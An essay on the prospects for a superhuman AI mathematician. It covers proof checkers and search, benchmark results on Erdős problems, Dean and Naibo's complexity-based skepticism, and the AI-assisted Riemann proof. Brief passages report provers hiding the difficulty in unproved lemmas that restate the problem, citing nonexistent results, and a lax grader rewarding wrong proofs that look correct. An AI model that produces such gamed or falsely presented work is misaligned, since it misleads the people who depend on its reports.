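Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes in his talks the idea that an AI system trained on human mathematics cannot surpass it. In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, he says that skepticism about such a system often rests on the beliefs that human-made training data limits AI and that results from logic and complexity theory, such as Gödel's theorem, are insurmountable barriers.

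Arora's answer to the first belief is self-improvement. A model learns from human proofs which steps are plausible. When it combines such steps in a new way and the proof checker accepts the result, it has learned something that was in no human text, and it can train on that result. In the abstract of another talk, Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, Arora lists the ingredients as synthetic data, reinforcement learning, and reasoning with tools that include a proof checker.

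The prover built by Arora's group illustrates the claim. Jiang and colleagues list its results on miniF2F, whose test set has 244 formalized competition and course problems. In February 2025 the first version solved 64.7% with up to 25,600 attempts per problem. Six months later the second solved 92.6% with 1,024, so the model had become much more likely to succeed on any one attempt. Across all systems, the best published score rose from 29.2% in September 2021 to 99.6% in July 2025, though computing budgets varied too much for a controlled comparison. All of these problems are exercises. Arora also claims that the process leads past the best people, but that depends on whether it continues to work on problems whose answers no one knows.

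### AlphaProof and what replaced it

AlphaProof was the first widely noticed system to combine translation into Lean, proof search and training on verified proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and each proof that Lean accepted strengthened the model. According to Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, the million problems became about 80 million formal statements. Many translations must have changed the meaning, but this did little harm during training because AlphaProof could still practice on a mistranslated problem and Lean could still check the result.

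AlphaProof continued to train during the 2024 Olympiad. It generated variations of each contest problem, proved those, learned from the proofs and returned to the original. It solved three problems, one of which only five human contestants solved, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. But people had translated the problems into formal language first, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

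*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, which works quite differently. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts a proof in Lean, leaves holes where it is stuck and revises the draft when Lean reports errors. The original AlphaProof is a tool for filling the smaller holes. Lean cannot rank unfinished drafts, so a cheaper language model does, and the system builds on the highest-ranked ones.

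Google DeepMind obtained its nine Erdős results of May 2026 by running this system on 353 formal statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The researchers then retested the nine Erdős problems with simpler systems. A bare loop of Gemini and Lean, without AlphaProof or the ranking, solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. AlphaProof alone solved none, and the bare loop with smaller language models also solved none. On these nine problems, then, a strong general model with a proof checker could replace the specialized prover. The retest didn't include the other 344 statements, so it's unknown whether the bare loop would have solved any of them.

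### The arithmetic of search

A proof checker also makes a low success rate tolerable. If each attempt has a chance p of giving a correct proof, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the system will find at least one correct proof about 99% of the time.

Something still has to pick the few correct proofs out of the 500. Suppose a grader passes every correct proof but also passes 2% of the bad ones. In 10,000 attempts there are about 100 correct proofs, all of which pass, and 9,900 bad ones, of which 198 pass. Only 100 of the 298 accepted proofs, about a third, are right. The general formula for the share that is right, where f is the rate of false passes, is p / (p + f(1 − p)). The harder the problem, the worse the result:

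| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance of a correct proof in 500 independent attempts | Share of accepted proofs that are right if the grader passes 2% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nearly 100% | 85% |
| 1% | 99% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 5% |

If only 1% of attempted proofs are correct, a grader must pass no more than about one bad proof in 10,000 for 99% of the proofs it accepts to be right. Two graders who each pass 2% of bad proofs would come close if their mistakes were unrelated, but language models often miss the same errors. Bad proofs are also hard to spot. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. In other cases it cited nonexistent results. Lean rejects both kinds of attempt because a step is still unproved.

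False passes do even more damage in training. If a grader passes 2% of wrong proofs and the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, two thirds of the rewards would go to wrong proofs, and the model would learn to write wrong proofs that look correct. An exact proof checker removes this problem as long as the formal statement matches the intended one.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 problems, and the system always solves one of them and never solves the other 99. Then 500 attempts at a randomly chosen problem have a 1% chance of producing a solution, the same as a single attempt.

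The best data on this come from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the main website for the Erdős problems, chose the open problems he considered hardest and most interesting, and the test turns them into 68 formal conjectures. Five AI models each had one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance and a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, solved two, and the other four solved none.

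The researchers then ran Astra repeatedly, often with a larger budget. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved three more in some attempts but not others, and none of 56 others in 172 attempts. Overall, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded (about 7%). If every attempt had had the same independent 7% chance, the odds against ten successes in ten attempts on the first two conjectures would be more than a billion to one. Most of these conjectures were evidently either within Astra's reach or beyond it, and repeated attempts helped with only a few.

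When one attempt at a problem fails, others are more likely to fail too, for several reasons. Arora describes "cognitive wells", in which a model settles into one line of thought and cannot get out. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the few models that are good at mathematics are much less diverse than mathematicians and solve many of the same problems. Running a second company's model therefore adds less than asking a second mathematician.

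Optimists can reply that a training loop does not have to repeat the same attempt. AlphaProof learned between attempts from the variations it had proved. Newer models also improve the odds. At the same nominal $300 budget, OpenAI's previous model solved no problems and Astra solved two.

### Computing power, breadth and neglected problems

With more computing power, the loop can produce more mathematics, both by making more attempts and by training a better model. By the rough estimates in Szegedy's slides, the computing used to train well-known AI systems grew about a millionfold between 2012 and 2020. Companies now also use large amounts of computing on a single problem. OpenAI's 2026 work on Navier–Stokes ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once, and they wrote about 130 billion tokens.

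Spending more does not produce proportionally more results. A single round of attempts on Bloom's conjectures cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 each. All the attempts cost over $220,000 and produced five, or over $44,000 each, although some of that money went to solving the same problems again. Tsoukalas and colleagues also found diminishing returns from adding attempts. The argument from scale is therefore stronger for training than for search.

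Companies seem likely to keep paying for both. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies care about the subject because they see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

Language models' breadth of reading also supports early dates, because a model has read something of nearly every field of mathematics, while a mathematician knows only a few well. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's website had not marked as solved. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved in the months after October 2025. Most of that help was literature search,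 but in many cases the models combined existing theorems into new or better solutions.

Breadth makes it harder to tell whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one problem GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Olympiad.

A system can also succeed by trying problems that nobody else has time for. Tao said in early 2026 that autonomous systems suit the long tail of obscure problems because people can run them on many at once, and such problems often have straightforward solutions. According to The Decoder, he estimated that 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. A database of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven showed a success rate in the same range.

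Even a 2% success rate gives 20 solutions in a sweep over 1,000 problems, and with a proof checker nobody has to read the other 980 attempts. Without a checker, people have to read them all. Jiang and colleagues describe a sweep in which a model wrote arguments in ordinary language about 700 conjectures listed as open, and experts then judged them. The sweep settled 13 conjectures, but the solutions to eight of those were already in the literature.

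Sweeps have since grown, and OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems for its October 2026 release. The catalogue contains 719 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Jiang and colleagues warn against calculating a success rate from these numbers, because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs. Tao made the same complaint about the whole field in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The two report every attempt in the main round of their own test, so their 3% success rate is a better guide to the hardest Erdős problems than any company's catalogue.

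### Missing libraries and wrong statements

A formal system can only use mathematics that someone has formalized, and some fields have been formalized more fully than others. AlphaProof Nexus's successes cluster in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature, which is the kind of boundary between fields that Szegedy feared. Elsewhere, a model may find a correct argument but have to rebuild standard theory in Lean before it can finish, which can take more work than the argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

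Autoformalization is now moving that boundary. Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., turned the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, working only from the paper. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a hundred times longer. Even so, Auguste Poiroux, who worked on the sphere-packing project, told Scientific American that many areas still lack the building blocks. It looks increasingly as if money could fill these gaps, and they should matter less by 2030 than they did in 2024.

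Incorrect formal statements do little harm in training but are a more persistent problem in research. For two Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus first proved statements that used ordinary density where the question needed upper or lower density, though it also solved the corrected versions. The nine Erdős statements it settled belong to seven problems, and by Adamczewski and Bloom's count it unambiguously resolved four of them. For the other three, the formal statements covered only a part or a variant of the question, or the question needed interpretation.

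Developers can catch some errors in formal statements. For the integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues made the agent prove that each formal definition produced the right first few terms before it could attempt the conjecture. This check catches many errors in the definitions but none in the statement of the conjecture. Bloom reviewed every statement that his team had translated automatically. Such a review requires an expert but takes far less time than reading a long proof.

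### Models that reason in ordinary language

The most serious problem for the argument is that formal training turned out to be unnecessary. Two systems reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025. OpenAI's, an experimental general-purpose model, wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and former medalists gave them 35 of 42 points. Google DeepMind's model got the same score with official certification. Both beat AlphaProof's total from the year before without anyone translating the problems into a formal language for them.

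AI systems also did well on harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In October 2026 the First Proof project tested five systems on ten research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had not yet published. Thirty experts graded the written proofs. Jiang and colleagues report that Astra passed on seven problems with one request per problem, for a total of $36, while a system that ran many more steps passed on nine and cost $1,888.

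Some mathematical answers can be checked without Lean. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude had found, and others could check it with ordinary algebra. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result showed the potential of language models to become the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had foreseen. If so, they are developing by a different route from the one Szegedy recommended.

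Part of the explanation is data. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that ordinary-language systems tended to invent plausible but wrong steps, but had orders of magnitude more text to learn from than formal ones. The prediction that a system would have to learn mathematics in a formal language was wrong, but developers still use the broader idea of learning from checkable answers to train general models. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model partly on mathematics questions whose final answers a program could compare with known ones.

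People still have to check written proofs, and First Proof's organizers accounted for that effort in their scoring, under which a wrong solution could earn less than a blank page. In TWIML AI's 2025 interview *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy continued to contrast error-prone informal reasoning with the provable correctness of formal systems. Developers now often use the two in sequence. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January 2026, Harmonic's system Aristotle put the proofs into Lean. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the Lean work took another 17.

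## The case for caution from computational complexity

The optimists' plan is a search in which a system produces attempts and a proof checker picks out the ones that work. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no such search can settle every mathematical question. In the 1970s they proved that even quite simple kinds of mathematics contain questions that would take any computer impossibly long. The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo concluded from these results that open problems would stay hard however good AI became.

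They first made the argument in Dean and Naibo's *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). A guest post on Silicon Reckoner the next year, Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, gives it in a simpler form, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. This task corresponds to a general problem: given some axioms and any statement, decide whether the statement follows from the axioms. The difficulty of the general problem approximates the difficulty of finding proofs.
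3. For most of the axioms that mathematicians use, the general problem is extremely hard.
4. No computer that anyone can build will solve a problem that hard in general.

It would follow that settling significant open questions is inherently difficult, and that AI will not radically change this. Dean and Naibo expected AI to become routine for checking proofs and perhaps for exploring conjectures. They thought finding proofs was different because there is no advance limit on how long the search may take.

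The least obvious step in the argument is treating mathematics as the single problem of deciding what follows from a list of axioms, and Dean and Naibo defend it against several objections. One is that mathematicians write informal proofs, so a measure based on formal proofs overstates the difficulty. They reply that finding the idea usually takes far more work than filling in the details. Another is that mathematicians care about what is true, which is not the same as what follows from a particular list of axioms. But deciding what is true is even harder, so anyone who raises this objection should expect even less from machines.

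### Why no method settles everything

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert and his collaborators hoped to find a mechanical procedure for determining whether any given statement follows from a set of axioms. Heinrich Behmann, who named this the "decision problem", compared the search for a solution to the medieval quest for the philosopher's stone. In 1929 G. H. Hardy was relieved that nobody had such a procedure, because if someone did, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

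Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether a statement follows from a given set of axioms. The proof usually taught today starts with computer programs, some of which stop and some of which run forever. Suppose a predictor could determine which any program would do. A programmer could then write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no perfect predictor is possible. "This program stops" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, and the usual axioms prove it exactly when the program does stop. A procedure that decided what follows from the axioms would therefore be a perfect predictor, so it cannot exist either.

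Dean and Naibo argue that success at Go or protein folding tells us little about proofs. A general method for deciding what is provable would also solve many other problems, including some known to be unsolvable, and nobody expects a Go program to do that.

Undecidability does not prevent a computer from finding a proof that exists. The computer can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one until it reaches a proof of the statement. If there is no proof, the search goes on forever, and the computer has no general way of knowing that it should give up. Looking for a refutation at the same time doesn't always help, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the usual axioms leave some statements with neither a proof nor a refutation. Even when a proof exists, the search might take too long to find it.

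### Problems that are solvable only in principle

Mojżesz Presburger studied arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Its statements are fairly simple, for example that every whole number is either some number added to itself or one more than that. In a 1930 paper, he gave a procedure that decides every such statement, so Church and Turing's result does not apply here. When programmers ran the procedure on computers in the 1950s, it could not finish even on very simple formulas.

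Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that every procedure for deciding Presburger arithmetic (arithmetic with addition but no multiplication) is very slow on some statements. For any such procedure there is a constant c such that, beyond a certain length n, some statement with n symbols takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps. If c were 0.1, a statement of 50 symbols would need about four billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. A statement of 100 symbols would need 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Fischer and Rabin also proved that some true statements have no short proof, so even a system that guessed well could not prove them quickly.

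It can also be difficult to determine whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. The obvious method is to try every combination of true and false for its variables, but n variables have 2ⁿ combinations. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that this problem is as hard as any in a large class of search problems. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for all the problems in this class, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

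In 1973 James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, published a critical report on AI research. He described a "combinatorial explosion" in which the number of possibilities grows so fast that it cancels any gain in computing power, and he named theorem proving as an area where this had disappointed people. His report contributed to the first "AI winter", a period when interest in the field fell sharply. In a talk the next year called "Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence", Rabin warned that rather short statements would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impossible to prove in practice.

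The "almost always" goes beyond what Rabin had proved. His theorem with Fischer shows that extremely hard statements exist at every sufficiently large length, but not how common they are or whether anyone would want to prove one. Dean and Naibo's argument has the same gap.

Better hardware does not remove the combinatorial explosion. Dean and Naibo point out that AI chips carry out many operations at once, but only a fixed number, while the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work doubled with every added symbol, OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem could handle statements only about 13 symbols longer than a single agent could in the same time.

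### "There exists" and "for all"

A theorem about all possible statements does not settle whether the ones mathematicians care about are easier. Dean and Naibo therefore also looked at which problems computers had solved. They used famous lists such as the Millennium Prize Problems as a rough guide to significance, and as of 2025 they knew of no problem of that rank that a computer had solved. They also noticed that the solved problems had a different logical form from most famous ones.

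Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer checking even numbers in turn could refute the conjecture by finding one that isn't, but it could never prove the conjecture this way because there are infinitely many to check. Conversely, a search can prove that a number with some checkable property exists by finding one, but it can't refute the claim by failing to find one.

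| Form of the statement | Example | What one lucky find can do |
|---|---|---|
| There exists an n such that … | Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes | Prove it |
| For all n, … | Goldbach's conjecture | Refute it |
| For all n, there exists an m such that … | Beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2 | Neither |

The Riemann hypothesis looks like a claim about a curve in the plane, but it also belongs in the middle row. The logician Georg Kreisel first put it in this form in the 1950s. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published a version that uses little more than school arithmetic. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number n from 1 upward,

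σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ) for every positive integer n, where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality only just holds. A single n that broke the inequality would disprove the hypothesis, but checking values of n one by one could never prove it.

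### Three older computer proofs

Dean and Naibo examined three open questions that computers had helped to settle, and argued that the computer used brute force in each case. They use the term for a search that generates candidates and tests them in an order that depends on the program's general settings and not on the mathematics of the problem.

The Robbins problem, from the 1930s, asks whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker proved by hand that the answer is yes if two elements x and y exist for which "x or y" equals x. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found them. The successful run took eight days and 2.6 million attempts to rewrite one equation with another, after weeks of failed runs with other settings. The final derivation has 13 lines. The *New York Times* wrote that people would have called the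 proof creative if a human had thought of it.

Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution to the next problem. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. If every number from 1 up to some limit is colored red or blue, must some triple be all one color? Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek answered this in 2016 with a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be true. It found a coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 that avoids such a triple, and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, which gives about 10^1127 possible combinations. The solver skipped nearly all of them, but it still used more than four years of processor time, and the record of its work takes up over 200 terabytes.

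The third case is the only one that involved a language model. A cap set is a collection of points, each a string of n digits from 0 to 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Until 2024, the largest known cap set for strings of eight digits had 496 points. That year, a team at Google DeepMind found one with 512. In their system, FunSearch, a language model wrote short programs that ranked the points, and a simple procedure added points in that order, skipping any that would form a line with two already chosen. The system scored each program by the size of the cap set it produced and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. This took around 2.5 million rounds. Dean and Naibo call it brute force because the model had learned from ordinary computer code and had no special training on cap sets.

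That last judgment is debatable. There are about 10^1975 sets of points to choose from, so 2.5 million rounds is a very selective search. The team reported that neither random changes to the programs nor a different language model produced one of their best finds, so something about this model was guiding the search well. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the success is unexplained and ask whether it was luck.

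The cases also show that a good lemma can turn a "for all" question into a "there exists" question. The DeepMind team improved a bound on cap sets for strings of every length, which is a "for all" statement, by finding one finite object. This was enough because Yves Edel had already shown how to build an infinite family of cap sets from such an object. Winker did something similar for the Robbins problem. The form a problem starts in is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine will do on it.

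### What worst cases leave open

Proof search weakens the distinction between "there exists" and "for all" statements. Any statement that follows from the axioms has a proof, and the claim that this proof exists is itself a "there exists" claim that a proof checker can confirm. A search through proofs can therefore establish a "for all" statement that a search through numbers never could. Dean and Naibo concede this but answer that searching for such proofs is much harder in practice, partly because of mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every number by going from each number to the next. Induction often works only after the person or program finds a stronger claim to prove instead, and no general rule limits how complicated that claim may have to be.

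Computational complexity is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it applies to people too. Mathematicians can't decide arbitrary statements either, and they still prove theorems. Dean and Naibo accept that the task is hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people, which leaves open whether computers might be better at it. A logician raised this objection in the comments on their summary. He had long told people that computational complexity would keep AI from having godlike powers, but he didn't see why it should stop AI from finding proofs much faster than people do. He wrote that people also do a kind of brute force search when they look for an idea, and he guessed that mathematicians might have little left to add in perhaps 20 years.

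The useful question is how much computation it takes to find a proof that exists. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) traces this question to a letter that Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1956. A machine can always determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, because it can try all of the finitely many strings of that length. Gödel asked how fast the running time has to grow as n grows. The Church–Turing result doesn't answer this, and Fischer and Rabin's theorem answers it only for the worst statements, some of which are out of reach because even their shortest proofs are astronomically long.

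For statements with proofs of reasonable length, the computation needed to find one depends heavily on how well the search is guided. Suppose a proof requires five non-obvious ideas, with 100 plausible candidates for each. Trying every combination takes 100⁵, or 10 billion, attempts. If the system's mathematical judgment narrows each choice to ten candidates, it takes 100,000 attempts. If the system can recognize each right idea before looking for the next, it takes at most 500 attempts, even without that judgment. A proof checker provides some of this last reduction, since it can confirm that a lemma is true, but not whether it helps prove the final statement.

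One of the mathematicians in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) discusses AI in similar terms, measuring a proof's difficulty roughly by the sequence of hints a solver would need. He considers the possibility that AI cannot yet find proofs that need a long sequence of hints, but sees no reason to think this will still be true in two years, unless AI for some fundamental reason explores the possible hints much less efficiently than people do. He wrote this in May 2026, six months before the Riemann proof appeared.

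### After the Riemann proof

In their 2025 summary, Dean and Naibo named the event that would count most against their view: an automated system solving a Millennium-style question by something like brute force. They wrote that nothing in principle ruled out "tomorrow's newspaper" announcing this, but they thought it more likely that some partial success would turn out to resemble the earlier cases. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, came out that October and maintained that the results so far did not count against the inherent difficulty of finding proofs. Thirteen months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge steered that work, so it arguably was not done by an automated system, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution needed less human guidance and fits the description better.

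Provability is still undecidable, so no machine will ever settle arbitrary statements. But *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) challenges the claim that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, arguing that proving theorems is not its main purpose. Its example is Niels Henrik Abel's proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten the proof, while the theory that Évariste Galois later built around the same question transformed algebra. If that is right, Dean and Naibo's argument was about the wrong part of mathematics, but their conclusion about proofs would be unaffected.

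Dean and Naibo's argument relies on the difficulty of deciding arbitrary statements being a reasonable guide to the difficulty of famous conjectures, and it was a bad guide for the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis. A single exception could be luck, or a sign that people had misjudged one problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, argues that earlier results could be explained this way, because AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been naming in advance for decades as the test to watch.

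Dean and Naibo could still say that the machine used brute force. The neuroscientist Tony Zador takes a similar view in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves far more deeply than a person could, and notes that as far as anyone can tell the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. The original 17 million lines, like the Pythagorean-triples record, also looked like more than any person could ever take in. Kevin Buzzard remarked, as quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

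But the proof's length was misleading. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he had let the proof grow partly because he finds big numbers funny, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines five days after the release. That is shorter than the formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which formalizes an argument that people found and understand. No one has found a comparable way to shorten the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

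The proof's content doesn't look like brute force either. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes a 15-step explanation of the basic argument by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. The proof connects the prime numbers to elliptic curves, a kind of cubic curve, and to theta functions, which are infinite sums with many symmetries. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but that other constraints keep small. Combining these two facts gives the estimates that the proof needs. Dean and Naibo had listed using concepts from seemingly unrelated fields among the methods that people, but not brute force, use to solve great problems. Rubinstein's longer account runs to 265 pages and still has gaps, so it is too early to be sure how much of the proof people will be able to follow.

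Brute-force search may fail even on a conjecture that a single counterexample would refute. One such conjecture is the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about all polynomial maps that Claude helped refute in July 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the counterexample as a map of degree 7 in three variables. A general map of that kind has 360 coefficients, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps to test. Terence Tao, quoted in *Brute intelligence*, thought the example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

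Claude did use brute force if the term covers any process that generates ideas and tests them, and a record of how many dead ends it went through would help in judging how selective it was. But by that definition mathematicians use brute force too, as the logician who commented on the summary rightly said. The term would then no longer explain why machines should fail at problems that people can solve, which is what Dean and Naibo needed it for.

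Dean and Naibo promised a sequel on newer systems, including AlphaProof, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have replied publicly to the Riemann proof. Their paper does contain the beginnings of an answer, because they took seriously the possibility that the statements people choose to study are easier than arbitrary ones. They compared this to numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1, which have their own quick test for being prime. They called for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would measure how hard problems are, weighted by how likely mathematicians are to ask them, and noted that Rabin had seen the need for one in 1974. There is now plenty of data for such a theory to explain, including why repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra helped with so few of Bloom's conjectures.

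## The case that mathematical reasoning is no simpler than general reasoning

Dean and Naibo argued from theorems about computation, but a more familiar argument for caution starts from what mathematicians do. They read papers in ordinary language, notice that a problem in one field resembles a problem in another, plan months of work, and decide which half-formed ideas to keep pursuing. A machine that did all this as well as a good mathematician could presumably do a lawyer's or an engineer's work too. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick uses the term for an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer.

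Some forecasters call a task "AGI-complete" if nothing short of AGI could do it. If research mathematics is AGI-complete, someone who expects AGI in 2050 should not expect machines to do research mathematics before then, and someone who sees machines quickly getting good at mathematics should expect AGI soon. Both inferences assume that research mathematics requires general intelligence, so evidence against that assumption weakens both.

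People often confuse this premise with the claim that training on mathematics makes a model better at other work. A model might learn useful habits from proofs and still be far from AGI. Another model might excel at both mathematics and biology because its developers trained it on both, with no transfer between them.

### Mathematics as a route to general intelligence

Christian Szegedy made the fullest version of the optimistic argument. In a draft of his paper dated July 2019, he predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and he thought the best chance of this was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He reasoned that any question someone can state with complete precision is a mathematical question, including whether a computer program is correct and what follows from a physical model. A system that could learn to reason in almost any branch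 of mathematics should therefore be able to learn any science once someone had formalized it.

In Szegedy's version, a system that is strong in only one branch of mathematics would not count. He expected people to keep posing the interesting questions and setting the general direction, and other AI components to supply perception. He was mostly describing a very powerful reasoning engine that would sit inside larger systems.

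Much also depends on whether somebody has formalized the subject. Adam Kucharski challenged that assumption in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, written a few weeks after OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. He was responding to startups that present verified proofs as a route to general intelligence. His examples are Enlightenment attempts to put law and politics on a mathematical footing. The Prussian legal code of 1794 had over 17,000 articles, intended to cover every possible situation. Its drafters left technical terms undefined, so readers had to go back to Roman law to understand it. Judges could not consult earlier decisions, so they had to rely on their own interpretation where the code did not cover a case. In France, some courts added up fractions of proofs, and Voltaire complained that eight pieces of hearsay could count as a full proof.

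Kucharski concludes that people still have to choose what they want to know and what to do with the knowledge. His examples are good evidence that axioms don't settle what is fair, but not that a system good with axioms must be bad at everything else, since language models are trained on a great deal of law as well as mathematics. He undermines the inference from mathematical skill to general intelligence, but AI systems could still develop both at the same time.

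Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, researchers at OpenAI, value mathematics mainly for the habits it demands, according to a podcast summarized in Developments Today's *Math is becoming the proving ground for advanced AI*. One mistake can ruin a long proof, so a model has to keep its concentration, stay consistent and notice its own errors. Bubeck expects these habits to carry over to biology and materials science, and he compares this to schools teaching mathematics to pupils who will never be mathematicians. The comparison shows that people believe such habits carry over, but it isn't evidence that they do. Bubeck measures progress in "AGI time", meaning how long a model can keep up a coherent line of thought, and he estimated that this had grown in two years from minutes to days or even a week.

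Ryu's own experience fits the argument less well. After failing to solve a 42-year-old problem about Nesterov's method, a technique in optimization, in more than 40 hours of work without ChatGPT, he solved it with the model's help in about 12 hours over three evenings. But Ryu caught the model's mistakes and steered it toward better ideas, so the error detection that Bubeck hopes will transfer to other fields came from a person.

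Bubeck's colleague Noam Brown thinks instead that better general reasoning leads to better mathematics. When a Stanford mathematician proposed in 2024 that they work together on hard problems, Brown replied that OpenAI just had to advance general reasoning and the mathematics would follow. The mathematician then sent him the same unsolved problem after each new model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing its own limits*, the July 2025 model still couldn't solve it but for the first time recognized that it couldn't. So far Brown's approach has worked better than Szegedy's, since the models behind the 2026 results were mostly general-purpose language models and didn't require building a superhuman mathematician first.

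### The same obstacles everywhere

After the Olympiad gold medals in July 2025, Daniel Litt noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought the obstacles to autonomous research were largely those that keep AI from doing many other jobs: "Long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards, lack of training data, etc." (quoted in Willison, 2025).

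In his interview with Epoch AI, Litt singled out long context, the ability to keep track of a large body of work. At the time, no model could do anything that takes a person six months. He expected that once models could do software engineering on that scale, they would probably begin to do high-quality mathematics too, because "I don't think there's anything special about math in this regard". His interviewer, Greg Burnham, pointed out that Litt had also said models lacked good ideas, and Litt agreed that the two claims were in tension. He said that a new technique might be a hundred known things put together, which takes time, but he wasn't sure that time was all it required.

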